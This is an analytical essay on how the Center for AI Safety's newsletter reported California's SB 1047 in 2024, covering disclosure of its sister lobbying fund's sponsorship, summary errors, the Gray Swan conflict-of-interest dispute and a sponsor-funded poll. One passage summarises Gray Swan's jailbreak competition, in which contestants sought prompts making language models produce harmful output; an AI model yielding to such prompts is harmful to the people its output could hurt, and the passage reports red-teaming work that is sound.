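# How the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported California's SB 1047 in 2024

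## The newsletter, its publisher and their stake in the bill

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities and take precautions against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying organisation tied to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, was one of the bill's official backers. CAIS publishes a free newsletter, which covered the bill from its introduction to its veto.

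These are the main dates, with votes from the official history as it stands in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a bill-tracking page:

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces the bill.
- 21 May: the Senate passes it, 32–1.
- 15 August: the Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it with amendments, 11–3.
- 28 August: the full Assembly passes it, 48–16.
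- 29 August: the Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments, 30–9.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoes it.

Other accounts give slightly different counts for the last two votes. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The blog Astral Codex Ten later repeated both figures.

### The newsletter

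The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) started its *AI Safety Newsletter* around April 2023, judging by the index of issues it reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The newsletter came out almost weekly at first, but only about every three weeks between January 2024 and the veto. An issue usually has two or three stories with headings, each a few hundred words long, followed by a list of links with about a sentence on each. SB 1047 appeared in both the stories and the links.

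Each issue opens with "No technical background required." In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42*, published just after the veto, the editors thanked "more than 20,000" subscribers. That count excludes non-subscribers who read the forum copies or listened to the podcast version. Few readers of a newsletter for beginners are likely to have checked its summaries against the bill's text, so what the editors chose to tell them about the bill, and about CAIS's connection to it, mattered more than it would have in a trade publication.

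In the forum index, the issues of early 2024 carry the account names aogara, Corin Katzke, AlexaPanYue and "Dan H", who is Dan Hendrycks, the founder and executive director of CAIS. His name is on 28 of the 29 issues in the index, which runs to number 33 with a few gaps. Number 31, with the first story on SB 1047, lists only aogara and Hendrycks besides CAIS itself. It is unclear how much Hendrycks wrote, since directors often sign what their staff write, and a reader's comment under issue 39 thanks "Andrew" and "Alexa" for writing it up. But he was a named author of the newsletter during the months when he was also campaigning for the bill.

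### Two organisations with one director

CAIS is a US 501(c)(3) charity that does safety research, trains researchers and promotes safety standards. Lucido Data's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of the charity's filing for 2024, puts its revenue at $10.2 million and its assets at $12.6 million. Much of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) mentions millions in donations from him, and Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site hostile to the bill, counted about $10 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, the foundation he funds.

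US law limits how much a charity of this kind can lobby. The CAIS Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation, which can lobby without those limits. In May 2024, its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, explained on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, why it was created. He said that policymakers, including Wiener, had been contacting CAIS and, as quoted by Pirate Wires, "we wanted to have a vehicle that could do more direct policy work".

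The fund grew quickly, according to its tax returns. In its first return, reproduced on the data site Intellispect, it reported that it was formed in July 2023, had revenue of $718,870 that year and paid nothing to outside lobbyists. In 2024 it took in $3.58 million and spent $2.39 million, according to the return on a similar site, Siviq. It had four employees, and the two best paid were Varun Krovi, the executive director, on about $294,000 including benefits, and Calvin, on about $132,000. Hendrycks was its unpaid president and worked five hours a week.

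Nearly all the fund's income came from donations, and the public copy of the return withholds the donors' names. Friedman wrote in *California's Controversial AI Bill*, a critical guide also published by Pirate Wires, that the fund gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy. She may be right, but she abbreviated the fund's name to "CAIS" and may have meant the charity.

The two organisations are formally separate, and the fund answered no to a tax-form question about whether it was related to any other entity, which concerns formal control. But they shared a name and a leader, and the fund gave CAIS's web address, safe.ai, as its own. Outsiders, including officials, often confused the two. Staff of the state Senate's Judiciary Committee listed the Action Fund as a sponsor of the bill and then, thirty pages later, introduced a quotation from "The Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor". A newsletter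 reader who knew only that CAIS was a research charity would have had no reason to suspect that an organisation so closely linked to it was lobbying.

### What sponsoring the bill involved

In the US Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside organisation that backs the bill, campaigns for it and often helps to draft it. The two usages are easily confused. *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024), an article for Fortune, says that Wiener "sponsored" SB 1047, but in the Californian sense the bill's sponsors were the Action Fund and two partners.

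The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists the partners beside the Action Fund. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that campaigns for rules on AI. Economic Security California Action belongs to a progressive network concerned with corporate power and guaranteed income. It wrote to the committee about competition, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power that AI needed, so the bill should make cloud companies and model developers publish their prices and stop them from discriminating between customers. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits this group with the idea of CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill would have set up. The Action Fund's letter was about catastrophe and cited the 2023 statement, organised by CAIS, that "mitigating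 the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

Accounts differ on how much of SB 1047 the Action Fund wrote. Calvin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that Wiener had become interested in AI risk through conversations in San Francisco and published an "intent bill", a placeholder announcing that legislation would follow. Calvin said Wiener then looked for organisations to help turn it into a detailed text, and contacted the three that became sponsors. On The Cognitive Revolution, Calvin called the fund's contribution "technical advising" and added that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions about what went in. Goldman, who had no evident stake, reported that Hendrycks played "a big role in drafting" the bill. Pirate Wires claimed that the fund wrote it "in all but name".

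The first two accounts are broadly compatible, since an organisation can supply much of the wording while a senator decides what to keep. The Pirate Wires version needs evidence about who wrote which clauses, and the article offers only Calvin's remarks and Hendrycks's evident familiarity with the text. That version also fits poorly with the pricing rules and CalCompute, which look like another sponsor's priorities. Even by Calvin's modest description, the fund had helped shape the bill that its sister organisation's newsletter later summarised.

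The lobbying is easier to establish. Soon after the bill's introduction, Hendrycks posted a long defence of its provisions on X and linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged visitors to contact their legislators. On 2 July he testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passed it 9–1 the same day. In its 2024 return, the fund listed its sponsorship of SB 1047 among its activities and reported $501,237 in fees to outside lobbyists, about a fifth of its spending that year. That sum covers all its federal and state lobbying and isn't broken down by bill, so the fund paid lobbying firms at most that much for SB 1047 in 2024. Any staff time and legal fees (another $476,914, also for all purposes) spent on the bill would be additional. Readers could not have seen these figures at the time, because the fund did not file the return until November 2025.

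### The Gray Swan dispute

On Tuesday 16 July 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks's testimony, a start-up called Gray Swan AI launched publicly. It sold tools for testing the security of AI models and protecting them from misuse, and its website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". By the end of the week, Pirate Wires had published an article by Brandon Gorrell arguing that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest.

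Gorrell argued that companies would need products like Gray Swan's because SB 1047 would require developers of large models to adopt safety protocols and submit to outside audits. In his account, Hendrycks had helped write a requirement that a firm he partly owned could meet. If the firm's tests became the accepted standard, Hendrycks would gain influence over the industry as well as money. Gorrell had to correct the article because he had first written that the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would then have created, would designate the auditors. The bill's March text had given that office a role in accrediting outside certifiers, but the July version simply provided for third-party audits.

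Hendrycks responded on X before the article appeared. He wrote that the bill's audits were the kind an accounting firm such as PricewaterhouseCoopers does, and that they would check whether a company had done what it said it would do but would not judge whether its testing was good enough. He also said that Gray Swan had no plans to offer these audits and that he was not involved in any such work.

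This is a fair answer on audits, but Gorrell had a reply. An auditor checking that a developer had tested its model needs test results, and a tool like Gray Swan's Shade could produce them, so the firm could profit from the bill without auditing anybody. However, the bill would have created few customers. Wiener told the Senate committee that it applied only to a "very small handful" of developers, those training models at a cost of more than $100 million, and companies of that size already had testing teams. Gray Swan's likely gain looks speculative, though not zero.

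Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July that it held no position on SB 1047, would not design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements, and did not depend on the bill for its business. It also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. In November, Goldman reported the same commitment, citing Hendrycks's post on X. She also reported that he was advising Elon Musk's company xAI for $1 a year and had just begun advising Scale AI, a data-labelling company, for $12 a year, without equity in either.

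Astral Codex Ten valued the stake at about $20 million and wrote that Hendrycks "gave away" the shares after "trolls" had used them to discredit his lobbying. The post was sympathetic to the bill and relied mostly on anonymous supporters, and Gray Swan's statement did not give the shares' value or say how he would dispose of them. If the estimate is roughly right, Hendrycks gave up a great deal of money to keep working on the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he backed it for profit. But it would also mean that he had a large interest in an AI safety company when he testified on 2 July, before the company had announced itself publicly.

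The newsletter mentioned Gray Swan twice in the weeks that followed. In the link section of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39*, the editors announced that the "AI safety and security start-up" had "launched last week" and quoted the company's description of its business. The issue came out no earlier than 25 July, the day of Gray Swan's statement, because the same list includes Google DeepMind's near-gold result on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which DeepMind published that day. By then the dispute was public and Hendrycks had promised to sell or give away his shares. The editors did not mention the dispute or his role as the company's co-founder and adviser.

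The second mention was a full story in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #41* in September. Gray Swan had opened a competition to "jailbreak" language models, that is, to find prompts that make them produce harmful output they should refuse. The competition included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Gray Swan itself. Competitors had broken every model except Gray Swan's, which had held out against more than ten thousand attempts. The editors called this "good evidence" that protecting models from malicious use was more tractable than people had thought, and they credited Gray Swan's techniques in particular. They sensibly cautioned that competitors had only one prompt per attempt and no access to the models' weights, the internal parameters that an attacker could retrain. They did not list among the limitations that Gray Swan was judging a contest in which it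 was competing, although a reader could work this out from the story.

The text again omits Hendrycks's connection to the company. If he had divested as promised, he no longer stood to gain financially from the praise, and the omission is less serious than it would have been in early July. But he had co-founded the company and still advised it, and most newspapers would expect a writer to disclose that much, which would have taken only half a sentence. The links at the end of the same issue reported that SB 1047 had passed the legislature and was going to the governor.

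## February to July 2024: the first report and the passing mentions

The newsletter first covered SB 1047 on 21 February 2024, two weeks after Wiener introduced it. The lead story of issue 31 described the bill as a way to turn AI companies' voluntary safety plans into legal duties. It argued that companies have "strong commercial incentives" to abandon such plans, and pointed out that Microsoft and Facebook had fired their responsible-AI teams. The opening paragraph ended with a bracketed note that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had co-sponsored the bill.

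That note was hard to miss. But the editors did not explain what a sponsor does in California, so a beginner would not have learned from it that the fund had helped with the bill's text.

### Issue 31 and the bill as introduced

The editors wrote that the bill applied to "certain leading AI models" and exempted any model that would not outperform models already known to be safe. They left out the computing threshold that helped decide which models were covered. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as introduced, defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or one likely to perform about as well. The smallest data centre that the bill counted as a "computing cluster" could do 10^20 operations a second, so it would need about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to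 reach the threshold. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that amount. The omission was unfavourable to the bill, since the threshold was good evidence that it was aimed at very few companies.

A developer had to claim the exemption. Before training a covered model, it had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. It could make the determination if the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe, which is the case the editors described. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. One that could not make it before training had to follow the bill's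 other safety rules, but could test the finished model and try again.

The account of those other rules was mostly accurate. Developers would have had to protect a model's weights from theft, write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and adopt best practices from industry, academia and standards bodies. The editors warned, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, that securing weights might take years. They also reported that a developer could not release a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause a "critical harm". They did not mention that the developer also could not *train* a model if such a risk remained. That rule is much more intrusive, and it is hard to apply because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

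The newsletter's early coverage also did not explain how far the shutdown duty extended. The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". This left unclear whether a company that publishes its model's weights would have to shut down other people's copies, which it cannot do. Open-source developers objected to this for months.

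The summary made the bill's definition of critical harms look broader than it was. The editors listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and economic damage above $500 million, as if any cyberattack would qualify. Under the bill, the weapons had to cause mass casualties, and the cyberattacks had to target critical infrastructure and do at least $500 million of damage. The bill also covered damage of at least $500 million by a model that acted autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human, and other threats of comparable severity. The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. According to the Assembly staff, Wiener and the sponsors meant this condition to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere.

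The Frontier Model Division, the state office the bill proposed, would have had more power than the newsletter conveyed. The editors wrote that it would "gather information about corporate compliance". It would also have issued guidance and standards. Developers without a positive safety determination would have had to implement any guidance that applied to them, so the office would have come close to making rules. It could also have accredited outside firms to certify developers and charged developers fees to cover its costs.

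The editors wrote that the state's Attorney General "would be able to sue" a company that broke the law, but the first version of the bill required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe a company was breaking it. A court could impose a fine even if no harm had yet occurred. The editors put the fine at up to 30% of a model's development cost, which was the maximum for a repeat violation. The maximum for a first violation was 10%, and both percentages excluded labour. If a model cost $100 million to develop, including $30 million for staff, the maximum fine would have been $7 million for a first violation and $21 million for a later one.

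The story ended with a list of smaller provisions, which was sound but brief:

- **Customer checks.** Cloud companies would have had to collect the identity, business purpose and payment details of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years.
- **Incident reports.** Developers had 72 hours to report an incident. The editors mentioned only "concerning AI behavior", but the theft of a model's weights also counted.
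- **CalCompute.** The editors wrote that California "would establish" the public computing cluster. It depended on the legislature voting money for it in a budget.
- **Whistleblowers.** The editors correctly said that the bill protected employees from retaliation but offered them no reward for coming forward.

They left out the rules on public prices and fair access, the main concern of Economic Security California Action.

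The editors named as "important limitations" that companies would certify their own compliance and that the bill would "only apply to AI developers in California". The second was the plainest error, because the bill had no such limit. It defined a developer as any person or company that creates, owns or is otherwise responsible for a model, wherever they were based. In August, the editors wrote in issue 40 that the bill covered all companies doing business in the state.

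These mistakes don't consistently favour the bill. The editors exaggerated the first fine and the range of harms, but understated the regulator's powers and the bill's reach. Their slant shows more clearly in the two limitations they chose, both of which would trouble someone who wanted a stronger law. They did not suggest that the bill might cost too much or slow useful research, and they quoted no opponent.

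There may have been few opponents to quote in February, but there were many by the first committee hearing on 2 April. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

### The passing mentions

The editors briefly mentioned the bill in four of the next eight issues and did not disclose the sponsorship in any of them.

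The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32* and *AI Safety Newsletter #33* did not mention SB 1047, though the bill was relevant to a topic in issue 32. That issue criticized at length "regulatory markets", a proposal for governments to license private firms to regulate AI companies. The editors feared that AI companies would hire the most lenient firm. SB 1047 raised a similar worry because the state would have accredited private firms to certify developers, although the Attorney General would still have handled enforcement.

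*AI Safety Newsletter #34*, published in the spring, mentioned the bill again without naming it. Politico had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release, despite a commitment announced the previous November. The editors concluded that AI companies "should not be trusted" to keep such promises when they conflict with business interests. As one remedy, they suggested a California bill that would require companies to certify that they had dealt with catastrophic risks and would allow lawsuits against those that broke the law. A new subscriber could not have known which bill this was or that CAIS's sister organisation was sponsoring it. The editors were open about other advocacy in the same issue, reporting in its links that CAIS had "co-led" a letter asking the US Senate for more AI funding.

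In mid-May, around the time of the Senate vote, *AI Safety Newsletter #35* ran a story on AI lobbying. The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI had risen from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. Politico had described a campaign against strict safety rules, costing tens of millions of dollars and backed by companies such as Meta and Nvidia and by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Below this, the editors disclosed that the Action Fund "also engages in lobbying" and invited readers to donate. They referred to "our lobbying disclosures" and gave a CAIS email address, treating CAIS and the Action Fund as one organisation.

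This was the only disclosure between March and July. Since the story was about Congress, the editors had no particular reason to mention SB 1047. But readers learned only that the fund lobbied, not that it was lobbying for the bill the editors had recommended in the previous issue.

*AI Safety Newsletter #36*, from late May, mentions SB 1047 in a single link: "An explanation of SB 1047, a new bill in the California Legislature." The bill was by then more than three months old. The legislative database LegiScan, in *CA SB1047* (2024), records committee votes on 23 April and 6 May, and the full Senate passed the bill on 21 May. The editors did not report the Senate vote in this issue or the next three. The issue's lead story argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and that binding law was necessary, but did not mention the bill.

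#### Anthropic and TechNet

The missing disclosure matters most in *AI Safety Newsletter #37*, published in June. Under the heading "Recent Criticisms of OpenAI and Anthropic", the editors listed moves by Anthropic that "raise questions about its support for more safety-oriented policies". One was that it had joined TechNet, "a lobbying group which formally opposes SB 1047". Assembly staff did list TechNet among the bill's opponents that month. But the editors criticised Anthropic for its link to an opponent of SB 1047 without disclosing that their own sister organisation sponsored the bill.

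A reader objected in the comments below the issue that membership of TechNet "does not imply or require" agreement with all its positions. The reader also pointed out that Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, had supported some regulation in the same essay that the editors cited as evidence against the company. The first objection is correct. Companies join trade associations for many reasons, and Anthropic did not set out its own position on the bill until later in the summer. But members give an association money and prestige, so it was reasonable to ask about the membership. The editors could have asked Anthropic for its view of the bill, or at least told readers that they did not know it.

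The same issue also makes it hard to believe that the editors were running a planned campaign. It reported an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees calling for stronger whistleblower protection, but did not connect the letter to SB 1047. The bill contained such protection, and the Assembly staff opened their analysis of it with a long quotation from the letter.

#### July

*AI Safety Newsletter #38* led with the Supreme Court's decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. The editors argued that lawmakers now needed to write laws specifically about AI, "for example, California's SB 1047". The example is odd because a state bill would give federal agencies no powers. A charitable reading is that they meant a law that explicitly gives a regulator discretion. They suggested letting agencies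 interpret the definition of a "frontier model", but did not mention that June amendments to SB 1047 had given the Frontier Model Division a similar power over covered models.

The links in issue 38 included an article on Meta and a16z's opposition to the bill, followed by Wiener's reply. This was the first time the editors had named companies that opposed it, though they did not describe the objections. The only related line in issue 39, at the end of July, said that Meta was funding "an ad campaign against AI regulation", without naming a bill.

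### The amendments readers did not hear about

Meanwhile the legislature was rewriting much of what issue 31 had described, starting with modest changes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, by the April hearing the bill protected a developer that made a safety determination in error if it had acted in good faith, reported the error promptly and stopped operating the model until it complied. The 16 April version replaced the "positive safety determination" with a "limited duty exemption".

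The larger changes came in June. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists new versions on 5 June, 20 June and 3 July. The first two changed the bill as follows.

| | As introduced | 5 June | 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | The same, but the state could change the number of operations from 2027 |
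| Model retrained by another company | Original developer keeps duties for it | New company takes over above 25% of the original computing | New company takes over at 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Full shutdown | All copies and derivatives in a person's control | Exception for some openly licensed models | Only the model and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Exemption for models judged safe | Yes | Yes | No |

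MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a review by a firm that tracks state bills, explained that critics had worried ordinary technical progress would push more and more models past 10^26 operations. The cost condition exempts models that pass that threshold cheaply. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halves, a model of that size costs $50 million and is exempt, and a developer would have to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations before the rules applied. This helps small companies, but it also means that increasingly powerful models are exempt as computing gets cheaper. MultiState reported that supporters of regulation complained the change watered the bill down. The Assembly staff accepted that the legislature might have to revisit the figure if cheaper models proved dangerous. Wiener said in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters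 that it was "staying unchanged", and Orrick (2024), a law firm, was still quoting both conditions to its clients on 19 July.

The rules on retraining, or fine-tuning, were less satisfactory. The June versions set a threshold at which responsibility passed from the original developer to the company retraining the model. The fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was more lenient to that company than the 25% rule for models originally trained with less than 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and stricter for larger ones. Both thresholds were very high. The Assembly staff noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). A leaked estimate put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. Someone could therefore change a model's behaviour with very little retraining while the original developer remained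 responsible for it. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety under those conditions, and their solution was to let the state adjust the threshold later.

The critics largely got what they wanted on shutdown. CalChamber had complained that the 5 June exception was too hard to interpret, and the 20 June version limited the shutdown duty to what a developer controlled. The staff wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy". That was fair about a kill switch but less so about liability, because a developer still had to assess the risks from copies that other people had modified.

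CalChamber also objected that developers had to decide whether a model was exempt before training it, when they could only find out by training and testing it. The Assembly committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. The committee also required outside audits from 2028. These changes may help explain why From the New World, a newsletter campaigning against the bill, wrote in early July that the latest amendments "make the bill worse".

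Other opponents also continued to object. CalChamber's coalition welcomed the "important steps" taken for open-source developers but still thought the bill made AI "too risky" a business in California. 19 organisations had registered opposition by 18 June. More than 140 start-ups signed a letter, led by the start-up investor Y Combinator, against the bill. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta executive Rob Sherman told lawmakers that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe" and relied on "standards that do not exist".

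Fortune (2024) reported a different fear, that regulation would benefit a few large AI companies at the expense of their competitors. Meta's opposition and the $100 million threshold are some evidence against that. But even with the threshold, the bill could hurt a start-up that built its products on Meta's free models if it made Meta reluctant to release them.

The editors described neither the amendments nor these arguments in issues 37, 38 and 39, all of which came out after 5 June. At the end of July, a subscriber who relied on the newsletter would still have believed that models no more capable than known safe ones were exempt, which had stopped being true in June, and would not have heard of the $100 million threshold. That threshold was the sponsors' best answer to the start-ups, so leaving it out looks more like neglect than strategy.

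## August and early September 2024: amendments, opposition and passage

In August, shortly before the final floor votes, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* returned to SB 1047 at length in its lead story, "SB 1047, the Most-Discussed California AI Legislation". It reported the Assembly Appropriations Committee's vote of 15 August and said that the AI company Anthropic had "not yet weighed in" on the amendments. Anthropic did so in a letter dated 21 August, so the issue came out within about a week of the vote.

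### The summary and the disclosure

The editors disclosed in the third paragraph that the bill "is cosponsored by CAIS Action Fund", in the middle of a sentence about Wiener introducing the bill and what it aimed to do. In February they had disclosed this in a separate bracketed note. They again did not explain what a sponsor does in California, and they did not say anywhere in the issue that CAIS stands for Center for AI Safety.

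A reader commented below the issue that they had thought people at "Safe AI" were involved in the bill, and suggested that the editors make this clear. The reader said they had skimmed and wondered if they had missed it. The issue did contain a disclosure, which the reader missed despite already suspecting a connection, though one comment proves little.

The summary mentioned the $100 million threshold for the first time, though it had been in the bill since June. The editors applied it to systems that "cost over $100 million to develop", but the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices. A company that spent $70 million on computing and $40 million on staff would have been exempt, though a reader of issue 40 would have thought it was covered. The editors also left out the outside audits, which the August amendments brought forward from 2028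 to 2026.

### Supporters and opponents

The editors then cited a letter of support that "a group of renowned AI experts" had written earlier that month. The four signatories were the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the methods behind current AI. The editors quoted the letter's warning of "severe risks" and added Bengio's remark to TIME that companies racing for profit would not solve these risks themselves.

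The newsletter gave opponents a shorter paragraph, describing them as "some industry voices" and naming only the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). It reported a16z's claims that the bill would stifle innovation, close small businesses and let China take the lead in AI. It also called the firm "perhaps the most prominent critic", which was reasonable. Astral Codex Ten later described a16z's campaign as the most public and confrontational, but said the firm was only one of several major players and perhaps not the most politically powerful.

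The editors could have named many others:

- **8 May.** Trade associations wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee, in a joint letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry group, that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety.
- **By July.** Meta and the start-ups that signed Y Combinator's letter had come out against the bill. The editors had linked to an article about Meta's opposition in issue 38.
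- **6 August.** The National Venture Capital Association warned of "severe unintended consequences" in NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024).
- **Early August.** A member of Congress raised the bill's effect on openly released models in a letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published.
- **15 August.** Eight Californian Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, according to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. A news report of the committee vote, reposted as WebJosh's *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, listed OpenAI, Meta and Google as critics.
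- **16 August.** Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a statement against the bill.

The last two dates are so close to publication that the editors may have finished the story before they could include those events. They can hardly be blamed for omitting later ones. On 19 August, members of Congress told the Speaker of the state Assembly in another letter that the amended bill still had "substantial problems" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI's outright opposition, which drew a public reply from former employees, probably also came too late to include.

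Even without the late arrivals, the editors gave a misleading picture of the dispute. They wrote that "industry has raised concerns" while "public opinion favors SB 1047", omitting the Democratic politicians and academics who opposed it. They could have questioned those opponents' motives. The American Prospect found that three of the members of Congress, all representing parts of Silicon Valley, had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms in groups opposing the bill, counting employees' donations. That is a reason for suspicion, though politicians from Silicon Valley would probably listen to its companies even without the donations.

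### Wiener's letter and the a16z-funded academics

The newsletter next covered an open letter from Wiener to a16z and Y Combinator. The editors wrote that he "rightly observes" that many critics misunderstood the bill. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, gave two examples of misinformation that the letter addressed: that developers would go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, and that the bill would stifle innovation.

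Wiener was right about jail, because the California Legislature's text of 3 July did not make it a crime to fail to foresee misuse. A senior officer did have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so lying to the state could be a crime. The claim about innovation, by contrast, is a prediction, and a careful reader of the bill could still believe it.

The newsletter's own example was the shutdown duty, which it said reached only models under the developer's control and so would not prevent open-source releases "as academics who have received funding from a16z have claimed". Its description of the duty was correct, although the July text used the word "controlled" only for copies and derivatives, not for the covered model itself. The final text uses it for both.

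The argument about open models concerned modified copies as well as shutdown. Developers still had to consider the risks from copies that other people modified, so a company that could not control those copies might reasonably decide not to publish its weights.

The editors did not name the academics or say what funding they had received. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and a prominent academic critic, argued that the bill would stifle innovation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported her objection alongside a broader worry among critics about damage to the "ecosystem" of open models. It also reported Wiener's reply that he had limited key duties to models the developer controlled and had set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Issue 40 covered a16z's money but not this wider disagreement.

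It was fair to mention the funding, but in the next paragraph the editors cited a poll without saying who had paid for it.

### Who paid for the poll

The editors wrote that, "according to recent polling", 66% of California voters didn't trust technology companies to prioritise AI safety on their own, and 82% supported the bill's core provisions. Both figures match David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The firm interviewed 800 likely voters between 18 and 22 May, so the poll was three months old by then and predated the June amendments.

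The firm's summary does not name its client, but The American Prospect reported that CAIS's lobbying arm had commissioned a statewide poll in May that found 77% support. That was also the Binder poll's headline figure, and Economic Security Project Action, another of the bill's sponsors, attributed it to Binder in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The Action Fund almost certainly paid for the poll that its sister organisation's newsletter presented as a neutral measure of public opinion.

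The wording also helped the bill. Interviewers described a proposal to make companies test powerful AI systems for safety and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could, for example, shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. The printed description mentions no objections or costs. Support was 77% at that point and rose to 82% after voters heard more about the core provisions, and the editors used the higher number.

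Other pollsters got very different answers. The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, gave respondents arguments from both sides. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) described a new state agency that could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted its result just before the final votes. Wiener called the question "over the top", and he had a point, since a small start-up was very unlikely to spend $100 million on training a model. In September AIPI agreed on wording with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill, and published the result in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

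| Poll | Dates (2024) | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | The proposal, without objections | 77%, then 82% | Not published in the summary |
| AIPI | July | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt | 9–12 August | Mostly objections | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball | 13–14 September | Wording agreed with a critic | 62% | 25% |

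The September poll is the best of these because each side could object to the other's wording. It suggests the editors were right that most Californians who heard about the bill liked it, but that 82% overstated support by about 20 points. The September result was not yet available to the editors, but they could have used the July figure of 59%, which was more recent than the one they chose and came from a poll that included objections to the bill.

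### What Anthropic asked for and got

The story ended with Anthropic, which had sent a "Support if Amended" letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood, would support it if the legislature made all the changes it requested, and might or might not support it if the legislature made only some. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, Anthropic was the first major developer of generative AI to publicly signal that it was willing to work with Wiener on the bill. Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position.

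Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to penalise a developer before any damage had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state could easily require the wrong ones. It cited its own safety policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting but found ambiguous in many places when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic preferred to let companies write their own safety plans and to make them share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

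The editors listed four of its requests and ended the list with "and so on". The table compares those four, and some the editors left out, with the bill as passed.

| Request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored safety plans, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Large fines only for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety; court orders possible without either | Partly met |
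| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No Division, but another agency takes over some of its powers | Mostly met |
| Delete section 22604, on checks of cloud customers | Checks stay, with lower fines | Refused |
| Remove perjury | A signed statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury | Met |
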